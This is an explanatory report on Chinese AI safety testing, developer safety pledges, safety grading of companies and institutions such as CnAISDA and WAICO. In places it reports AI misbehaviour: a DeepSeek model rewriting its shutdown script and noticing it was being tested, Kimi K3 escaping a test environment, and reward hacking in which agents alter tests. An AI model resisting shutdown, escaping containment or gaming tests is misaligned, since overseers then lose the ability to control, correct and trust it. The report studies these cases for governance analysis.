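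The results for its safeguards were worse. When the testers adapted their attacks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 of those points. With these guardrails on, DeepSeek's model matched or beat comparable open-weight models, but anyone who runs the model from downloaded weights can leave them out.

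In the most worrying result, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often recognised that it was being tested. It may therefore have behaved better than usual, or it may have treated the test as a puzzle with no real consequences. Otherwise, the testers found that the model had only a limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly over long periods.

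This result also casts doubt on part of the open-weight framework that Concordia AI published the same month. Tse and colleagues left loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they saw no substantial evidence that open release worsens it. If guardrails reduce interference with shutdown from 40% to 12%, open release could increase the danger by letting people run the model without them. One benchmark doesn't settle the matter, but Tse and colleagues promised to add loss of control to the list if substantial evidence appeared.

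The test of DeepSeek's model was more independent than most. The developer did not choose the questions or control the conclusions, and readers know which model did badly. Its main weakness was that Concordia AI tested the model only through an API, which lets outside programs send it requests. Tse and colleagues say that an open-weight model needs an audit with full access to its weights, including an attempt to retrain it for harmful purposes. By the standard of Concordia AI's own framework, the test therefore probably understates the worst the model could do.

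Concordia AI also has professional ties to the companies it assesses. DeepSeek was its client, and Zhipu, whose model it used for comparison, was its co-author that month. A fixed fee reduces the incentive to please DeepSeek this time, but a firm that wants more such work still has reason to be tactful. Testers outside China have the same incentive when developers pay them. The published findings are critical enough to suggest that this incentive did not decide the result.

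The report shows that Chinese testers can name the models they test. A Chinese developer paid for a test, and a Chinese organisation published unflattering results that named the developer. CAICT's practice of hiding names therefore probably has more to do with its dependence on voluntary participation, or its ministry's duty to promote the industry, than with a general rule.

### Has a bad result stopped a release?

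As of early December 2026, no result from CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory, Beijing-AISI or Concordia AI is publicly known to have delayed a Chinese model, though officials or companies could have acted privately. Part of the explanation is that these organisations mostly test models that are already available. The two coding models that CAICT rated high-risk were open-weight, so a warning could reach their users but could not take the models away from them. If the "0813" in the name of DeepSeek's model is its date, as the company's naming habits suggest, the assessment appeared 15 weeks after that version.

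A test may still influence the next model. DeepSeek's August version was considerably safer than its April version, and the company chose to have outsiders examine it. But it is unclear whether any outside test result caused the improvement.

The best-documented delay came from a developer, Zhipu, which announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks.

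Zhipu first gave the model to selected security partners, who used it under controlled conditions. It then widened access, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Zhipu said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, so the delay gave partners a chance to repair some flaws in their own software before attackers had the same tool. But Zhipu acknowledged that once the weights were public, it would have no control over how people changed or used the model.

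The company had also deliberately created the danger by training GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks so that it could find vulnerabilities, then presented the model as a tool for defenders. Publicity may have been one reason for the delay, since warning that a model is too powerful to release yet is a strong advertisement for its abilities. But Zhipu gave up two weeks in a very competitive market, which makes the delay better evidence of concern than a pledge would be. The delay is much weaker evidence about the Chinese state, because no official or outside tester is known to have required it.

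Some Chinese scholars want the government to have that power. Zhou Hui, a deputy director of a research office at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. AI Safety in China reports that he wants it to follow a general AI law and to carry strict conditions to prevent abuse. The government would then need testers to examine models before release, and CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory are the most obvious candidates.

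## Safety commitments by Chinese developers

No outside tester in China can stop a release, so the company that built a dangerous model usually decides whether to release it. Chinese developers have promised in writing to test their models and manage the risks. A few have also accepted a delay or a weaker product for safety reasons, and at least one of them was not among the first to sign the main Chinese pledge.

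### What makes a promise informative

A promise is informative if a company that means it is much more likely to make it than a company that doesn't. It has to be public, so that others can hold the company to it, and specific enough for two readers to agree on whether the company has broken it. Readers also need some way to check. Keeping the promise should require the company to give up time, revenue or performance, because even a developer with no interest in safety will promise to do what it would have done anyway.

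A public promise to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague for outsiders to check and doesn't rule out any particular release. A promise not to publish the weights of any model that scores above 80% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known vulnerabilities, would be much more useful. Outsiders could run the test themselves, and the promise would have ruled out Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5%. No Chinese developer is known to have promised anything so definite.

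### The Seoul and AIIA pledges

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea organised in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, though *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached others.

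Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. Moonshot did not sign. Some of the pledge's wording is identical to the Seoul text, and Singer concludes that Seoul directly inspired the pledge.

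| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Clear responsibilities and enough resources to manage risk | A designated leader for AI safety and specialised teams |
| Testing | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, with outside evaluation where appropriate | Red-teaming before each release or update |
| Data | No separate promise | Checks for poisoned training data; encryption and access controls |
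| Infrastructure | Protection of unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders | Regular penetration tests and a plan for responding to incidents |
| Transparency | A published safety framework, and public reports on capabilities and limitations | Public information on capabilities, limitations, risks and safety governance |
| Research | Research on risks to society | Research on bias and on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |
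| Open-weight models | No separate promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Risk thresholds | Levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable, and a plan for reaching them | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if the company can't keep risk below the thresholds | No promise |

The last two rows matter most for frontier risk. A Seoul signatory has to decide in advance how much danger is too much, and give up the model if it can't reduce the danger below that level. An AIIA signatory has to define a baseline, but it could release a model that exceeds that baseline without breaking the pledge. The word "realistic" also leaves it free to choose a baseline that its models already meet.

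The two pledges also differ on what to test. AIIA signatories promise to prioritise testing of general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and of performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The list omits weapons and cyberattacks, so a company could do all the testing the pledge emphasises without finding out whether its model helps people make a nerve agent.

The Chinese text is more thorough on data and infrastructure. Its line on open-source projects is also relevant to models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen, although the word "appropriate" is vague.

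Singer suggests that the government wanted to show support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines could have looked too restrictive. Another reason may be that the signatories included two state telecoms operators and the image recognition company Megvii. None of these was known for building the most capable models, so a promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability would have meant little to them.

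The pledge may matter more in China than its voluntary status suggests, because MIIT guides the alliance. According to Singer, AIIA working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company therefore has a good reason to keep its promises, since officials may later make them compulsory. But it has an equally good reason to sign without believing in them, because refusing could look uncooperative to the ministry. Official backing therefore makes the pledge weaker evidence of what the signatories think.

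Western companies' promises to stop have not proved very durable either. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of developers' safety practices by the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting alternative. Still, critics could see this retreat only because the companies had published their pledges. An AIIA signatory could decide never to pause for any danger without having to withdraw a published promise.

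### Reports on the first seven months

In July 2025 DeepSeek and other large signatories disclosed how they were carrying out the AIIA commitments. Few voluntary pledges lead to any public follow-up, so this counts in the alliance's favour. But the companies were describing their own work, and a developer can truthfully report that it has a safety team and tests its models before release even if the team is small and the tests are easy.

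A dispute soon followed over another text from the same month. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a second round of commitments, made under CnAISDA at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. It calls DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from this round. The opposing view is that there was no second round and that the text was AIIA's plan for follow-up work, which companies had not signed because it listed future tasks.

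The status of the text DeepSeek did not sign is unclear, and if it was only a work plan, the missing signature means nothing. DeepSeek had just reported on the first pledge, which makes a deliberate withdrawal less likely. In 2026 it decided to pay for an outside test and let the testers publish the results. That decision is much better evidence of its attitude than the missing signature.

AI Frontiers also reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. A year later, Zhipu still had not published a framework with thresholds, which was the central Seoul promise.

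The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed safety disclosures for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm found published safety results for the specific model in only 31 cases, and only nine of these had results available to the public by launch day. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

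Without the same count for American and European developers, the 3.6% can't show that Chinese companies are unusually secretive. The Chinese count also starts more than three years before the AIIA pledge, and companies may have tested many of the models privately. A developer that releases ten sizes of one model may reasonably test only the largest.

The AIIA transparency clause requires little of signatories, who can comply by telling the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks without ever publishing a test score. Seven of the nine developers had signed the pledge, directly or through a subsidiary. Test results published after launch are of limited use to customers who have already built products on the model.

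Thirteen companies later signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents. The 2024 pledge had mentioned agents only as a subject for research, so a new one was overdue by the time agents were spreading through China in 2026. Like the first pledge, it is weak because the signatories would suffer little if they broke it.

### Zhipu's promises and its two-week delay

Zhipu signed both the Seoul and the AIIA commitments and has disclosed more about its safety work than its Chinese competitors have. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded that the company had 20 to 30 full-time technical staff working on safety across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Zhipu also had a written policy to notify a regulator promptly if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. At the time, OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside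 body in that situation.

This policy would be valuable if the regulator knew what to do with the warning. But the public can't check whether Zhipu follows it, because the notice goes only to the authorities and the company has not published a safety framework that explains the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) also reported that Zhipu was working on a plan for existential risk. By June 2026, the institute's reviewers had given the company an F for existential safety, objecting that it deferred entirely to government guidance, which one of them called "complete passivity".

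Zhipu's two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights in August 2026 was more impressive. Unlike the notification policy, it was public, specific and easy to check, and it required Zhipu to give something up.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares Zhipu's restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Registration can continue for as long as a model is in use, whereas Zhipu's restrictions ended when it published the weights. An open-weight developer has few other choices, though. It can delay the release, weaken the model or keep the weights to itself.

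A month before Zhipu delayed the release of its model, the company's founder, Tang Jie, had argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, notes that Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, so Tang was also defending his company's business. Zhipu waited despite its founder's position, which makes the delay somewhat better evidence of real concern. But the decision covered only one model, and Zhipu did not say what test score would lead it to delay the next one or what result would make it cancel a release.

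### Risk warnings for investors

Zhipu and MiniMax also disclosed AI risks in their IPO filings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* (2026) treats these filings as a new way to see how major Chinese developers discuss safety.

A stock-market filing has an advantage over a pledge because investors and regulators can take action against a company that misleads them. But the filing's risk section mainly protects the company from complaints that it hid something, so lawyers tend to list anything that might hurt the share price, from new regulation to a lawsuit over a chatbot's answers. A warning that AI could cause serious harm shows that the company has thought about its liability, but it doesn't commit the company to spend anything on preventing the harm.

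Filings could become more useful over several years. If a company describes a safety committee in one filing but not in the next, investors can ask what happened to it.

### Moonshot makes its model worse at hacking

On 24 October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to attack computer systems. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot tried to preserve the model's general coding skills.

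On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the restricted model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The restricted model still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability but did not reverse it.

This approach suits open-weight models better than most safeguards do, because restoring knowledge a model never learned is harder than removing a filter or training away refusals. Attackers could still train the model on cyber material, but this would take data, skill and computing power, and Moonshot has not shown how much of each.

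Moonshot also says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is closer to a threshold than anything in the AIIA pledge, and it concerns a severe risk. But it is only an aim, and the limit rises whenever another company releases a model that is better at hacking. If a closed American model became twice as capable at hacking next year, Moonshot could release a far more dangerous model than K3.1 Pro and still follow the principle.

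The decision may also have less flattering explanations. In August, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) had reported on Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment, so Moonshot had a reputation to repair. Eight days before the announcement, the government had also proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware and finding vulnerabilities. The draft controls are unlikely to have caused the decision, since a developer has to filter its training data well before a model is ready, although Moonshot may have known earlier what officials were planning.

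Whatever its motive, Moonshot gave up performance that some customers would have paid for, and it quantified the loss. Moonshot was not an original signatory of the AIIA pledge, while many companies that did sign have published no comparable sacrifice. This is a good reason not to use the list of signatories to rank companies by their concern about safety.

### DeepSeek's safety research

DeepSeek has published safety work but no general policy on dangerous models. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score in training without doing the task as its developers intended. For example, a coding agent might change the test it is supposed to pass.

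The research is relevant to loss of control because cheating on a small task resembles the escapes from test environments described in TC260's latest framework. It is also ordinary product development, since customers don't want an agent that pretends to have repaired their software. DeepSeek would have a reason to solve this problem even if it had no interest in catastrophic risk. Publishing the methods is a small contribution because competitors can use them too.

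The outside assessment that DeepSeek paid for in November was more damaging to the company, because it exposed weak safeguards and a tendency to interfere with shutdown. DeepSeek hasn't told the public how bad a result would have to be for it to withhold a model, and neither its research nor the assessment contains such a rule.

### A new department at ByteDance

In October 2026, Seed, the AI laboratory of TikTok's owner ByteDance, set up a department called Alignment & Preparedness to control the most advanced models. ByteDance already had a large AI laboratory long before then. News of the department first came out through an internal email, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The next day, 14 October, Seed advertised 10 research positions in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California.

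凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) describes three lines of work for ByteDance Seed's new AGI safety department. The department will write rules for how models should behave and build a system for evaluating them. It will look for ways to improve safety training at every stage of development, partly by having models attack and defend against one another automatically. It will also prepare for unknown risks by developing ways to monitor dangerous behaviour, block it and trace its cause.

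AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed promised the team computing power and other resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. Seed also said it would seek independent testing. The promise about computing power could require a larger sacrifice than any other safety commitment by a Chinese developer, because chips used by a safety team can't be used to build the next product. Outsiders can't check whether Seed keeps this promise unless ByteDance publishes how it divides its chips, and even then they could disagree about what counts as "comparable".

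The state-backed newspaper The Paper described Seed as the first Chinese frontier laboratory with a standalone safety and alignment department. If so, the first clause of the AIIA pledge, which commits companies to set up specialised teams for assessing AI risks, has had less effect than its wording suggests. ByteDance's cloud company agreed to it in December 2024, 22 months before Seed announced the department. Companies could meet the clause with staff who dealt with content, data leaks or ordinary cybersecurity.

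The department's name recalls OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and much of the planned work resembles work at American laboratories. ByteDance may be imitating them, but that would not make the research less useful. In its recruitment notice, Seed gives a commercial reason for the work, calling safety and alignment core capabilities that will determine whether models can be deployed at scale. A company that believes this will invest heavily in making agents reliable, but it may be less receptive to a finding that a model shouldn't be deployed at all. Much depends on whether the head of the new department can delay a release, and ByteDance has not said.

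### Who publishes a frontier safety framework

A *frontier safety framework*, as described in the Seoul commitments, is a public document in which a company sets out which severe risks it tests for, what results would be unacceptable and how it would respond to them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish one. As of 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found none from Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

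No commercial Chinese developer is known to have published a complete framework of its own since then. Zhipu came closest in November, when it wrote the open-weight framework with Concordia AI. But that document gives guidance to open-weight developers in general, and co-writing it did not make it company policy. It would become a real commitment if Zhipu announced which zone its next model was in and who had made that decision. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also published a framework, but it is a state-backed research institute, and companies are free to ignore the lines it sets.

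Moonshot's principle on cyber capability and ByteDance's plan to write safety rules could each become part of a framework, but neither covers biological weapons or loss of control in any detail yet.

The institute found that Western companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At xAI, nothing connected a breach of the thresholds to the decision to release a model, so the thresholds did not really bind the company. Publishing an incomplete framework is still better than publishing nothing, since outsiders can identify the missing parts and press the company to add them.

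### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades developers about twice a year. Its latest grades, from July 2026, cover nine companies and are based on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, the head of Beijing-AISI.

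| Company | Based in | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain; US-owned | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
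| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American-owned ones 1.78. This gap is considerable, but the one between Anthropic and xAI is almost twice as large. France's Mistral came last. Zhipu and DeepSeek both fell from a D in the previous edition, while Alibaba's grade stayed the same.

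The Chinese companies did best on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy protection and labeling of AI-generated content. Zhipu and Alibaba got better grades there than Meta. This is roughly what one would expect, since the Chinese government checks their chatbots' answers and requires labels on generated images. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release.

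One objection to such an index is that it rewards companies for publishing documents, especially in English. A developer that tests carefully but reports the results only to its regulator will look worse than one with a well-written website. The institute admits that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official company reports are truthful. It also concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.

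The choice of indicators adds to the problem. Three of the ten indicators on information sharing cover schemes created by the G7, the European Union and the Seoul summit. None of the 37 indicators covers the AIIA pledge. Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek, unlike Zhipu, did not answer, so they lost credit on that indicator and missed the chance to describe their non-public work.

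The institute tried to correct for some of this by giving the experts a summary of Chinese regulation in each area, so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American habits. This may have helped the companies, since the institute says Zhipu's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflect the rules they operate under rather than their own leadership on safety. Language is also unlikely to explain the missing frameworks. If Alibaba had published a full one in Chinese, Zeng Yi would probably have heard of it, and Mistral and xAI failed even though they publish in English.

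The index is therefore good evidence of what companies disclose but weaker evidence of what they do. It is also partly out of date for China, because the institute stopped collecting evidence ten weeks before Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's critical outside assessment came even later. Moonshot and ByteDance were not among the nine companies in the index.

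## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as the Chinese equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, but it resembles the British institute more in its foreign contacts than in its domestic work. The British institute tests advanced models itself, so the British government doesn't have to rely on what developers choose to publish.

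An AI safety institute, or AISI, is a government-backed body that assesses and reduces risks from advanced AI. It can represent its country abroad, advise its government or test models. CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. Its leading figures advise the government, but some did so before CnAISDA existed. It leaves testing to members such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most thorough study of the association. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. It concludes that a small group of experts built the association because they were worried about catastrophic risk, while the government probably supported it in order to take part in global discussions. People close to a new institution may exaggerate its importance to interviewers,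 but the study's main findings are unflattering and include the lack of any visible staff or budget.

### A research network with an unsettled English name

The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development before safety, while its English name puts safety first. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may reflect an effort to emphasise safety to foreigners and development at home. The English name may also not yet have been settled, since Tsinghua University's own account of the launch, the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), uses both orders.

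"Network" is the more accurate description. The eight members were the same in July 2026 as at the launch:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

CCID is the surprising member, since it had played only a small part in international AI policy. It belongs to MIIT and coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative support, or represent industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

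Two of CnAISDA's eight members, CCID and CAICT, belong to MIIT. None belongs to the CAC, the regulator that can keep a chatbot off the market. The closest connection to the CAC is Zhou Bowen, who is listed among the leaders on CnAISDA's website and chairs WG9, the AI safety working group of the standards committee that the CAC guides.

Tsinghua University is central to CnAISDA. The association's address and telephone number are at the university, and many of its experts work there. Policy ideas often reach Chinese leaders mainly through academics, and Tsinghua has good connections with both the government and foreign universities.

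The government's role is much less clear. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, no official had publicly confirmed this before. Singer and colleagues had already suggested the NDRC as a possible sponsor. But "support" could mean anything from permission to use China's name to regular funding.

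A network spared the government from choosing among rival institutions, but it makes it hard to know who is responsible if nothing gets done. Just before the launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found that the website named ten experts but no director. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, an attendee's account, describes a loose network with no secretariat or executive body.

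### Four people who warned about AI

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao compared AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about extreme risks.

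Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. He chaired the advisory body that published China's ethical norms for AI in 2021. The norms called for AI to remain under human control. He and Yao later co-wrote an article in the journal Science that warned of an irreversible loss of that control.

Zeng Yi, the head of Beijing-AISI, has told the United Nations Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He appears among CnAISDA's leaders, although his institute is not a member.

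Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the association's most prominent public advocate, but its website did not list her when Singer and colleagues examined it. She announced the association in Paris and in an English-language newspaper column. In the column she also defended open-source models against the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had warned that releasing powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open-source models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find faults.

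Her position is hard to reconcile with the document CnAISDA presented at its launch. In it, the founders wanted the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", which is difficult when nobody can recall a model's weights after they are published.

In July 2025 Yao, Xue and Fu signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement from one of the scientists' dialogues. The signatories warned that future AI might deceive humans and escape control, and asked for red lines that other countries could verify. Yao and Xue had said similar things well before CnAISDA existed, so they probably didn't adopt these views just to make the association look serious.

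### From Bletchley to Paris

The British government held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China despite fierce opposition. A Chinese vice minister led the delegation, and China signed a declaration that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at the same summit. Chinese experts who already worried about these risks could now cite the institutes as an example and argue that China needed a counterpart if it wanted to join their discussions.

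Several groups competed for the job in 2024. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In July, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, publicly called for a Chinese institute, and a body with a name similar to an AISI's opened in Shanghai. Beijing-AISI followed in September. That month, Zeng also showed an audience at the United Nations a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the name CnAISDA later used in Chinese. In October, Beijing-AISI hosted a meeting with its British counterpart.

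That November, Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* gave three reasons why the government might be hesitating. The first was the rivalry between Beijing and Shanghai. The second was that China would be following a trend started by Britain and the United States, which would look awkward for a country that wanted to lead. China might also build an institute on a Western model to join a Western-led club, then not be invited. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco the same month with ten founding members. China was not one of them, though some Chinese experts attended individual sessions.

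The founders launched CnAISDA on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. They had left out the Beijing and Shanghai bodies that had been competing for national status. More than 60 experts took part, and the organisers counted over 140,000 online viewers.

By then many governments had become less interested in catastrophic risk. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and in June the United States removed "safety" from its institute's name. It had also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist in March. The listing didn't forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expected it to discourage technical cooperation. China had created a counterpart to the American institute just as working with that institute was becoming harder.

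### A plenary in 2025 and an evening workshop in 2026

In a June 2025 study, Singer and colleagues proposed using the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as an early test of CnAISDA's influence within China. The test was whether Chinese leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow.

CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first time one of the conference's main sessions had focused explicitly on safety. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has also warned about AI, spoke. But Concordia AI found little new about safety in the official summary of the speech by Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked leader.

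The commitments were not very concrete either. CAICT led the revision of the AIIA pledge that CnAISDA's members released at the plenary. The first five commitments stayed the same. In the rewritten sixth, companies committed to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, but the text did not define the risks. In a new seventh, they committed to take part in international dialogue. Concordia AI reports that five companies, including ZTE and Vivo, joined the original 17 signatories.

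A year later, CnAISDA held a smaller, more technical event during the same conference. The closed-door dialogue on 18 July 2026 had more than 70 attendees, including visitors from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) lists Yao's three main risks as misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Yao also described his team's work on automated tests of frontier models. Other speakers covered national AI capabilities, safety benchmarks and a scale for judging how mature an organisation's safety work is.

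The event's title included "critical infrastructure", but the published account doesn't mention power grids, hospitals or any other infrastructure. Participants may have discussed these in private. They also discussed what role AI safety research institutions should have, which suggests the question was still open 17 months after the launch.

The talk on safety maturity may have been more relevant in practice than the size of the event suggests. A researcher from Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory gave it, and TC260 has made the same subject one of its priorities for 2026. An idea discussed at a CnAISDA event could therefore reach a national standard through a member, though the laboratory could also take it to WG9 without CnAISDA.

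In October 2025 AI Frontiers reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that this has changed. CnAISDA is also not known to have tested a model jointly with a foreign institute or published a technical study in its own name. Its main public texts are the launch document and the revised company commitments.

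### Institutes in Britain, Canada, France and India

CnAISDA has no funding, staff, testing or research of its own comparable to the British institute's. The British institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. It tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and researches how developers could show that a system is safe.

Canada, France and India are fairer comparisons, because they also built their institutes from existing organisations. Choosing a network is therefore not peculiar to China or to authoritarian governments, and it isn't good evidence that a government wants a safety institute only for appearances. CnAISDA's founders also paid more attention to extreme risks than France and India did. When those two countries announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to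 control. A month later, CnAISDA's founders proposed early warning thresholds for systems that might threaten human existence.

Proposing thresholds is much easier than measuring whether a model has crossed them. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that Shanghai builds much of the testing infrastructure while Beijing works out which risks to test for, and that foreigners have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. This division of labour could work as well as a central institute if the testers could examine unreleased models. But Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory has legal authority to demand access to other developers' models. The laboratory also builds frontier models itself, so rivals might hesitate to let it see theirs.

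### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China now has a much larger institution for AI diplomacy, with clearer official status than CnAISDA has ever had. Premier Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference, and representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create it on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai.

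WAICO's founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, but no major Western democracy. They agreed to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", though most of the early promises concern development. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi presenting WAICO as a response to the Global South, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports his pledge of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Safety was also a modest part of the action plan released at the conference, one of eight core actions according to 人民网's *从守安善用到全球普惠，这是中国AI的“操作系统”* (2026), a commentary from the party newspaper's website.

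WAICO has not replaced CnAISDA, because WAICO's members are governments, while CnAISDA brings together researchers, including some from countries that have not joined WAICO. Two days after the signing, CnAISDA hosted British and American visitors in the same city. WAICO could still draw money and officials' attention away from CnAISDA, and it could later create its own safety programme.

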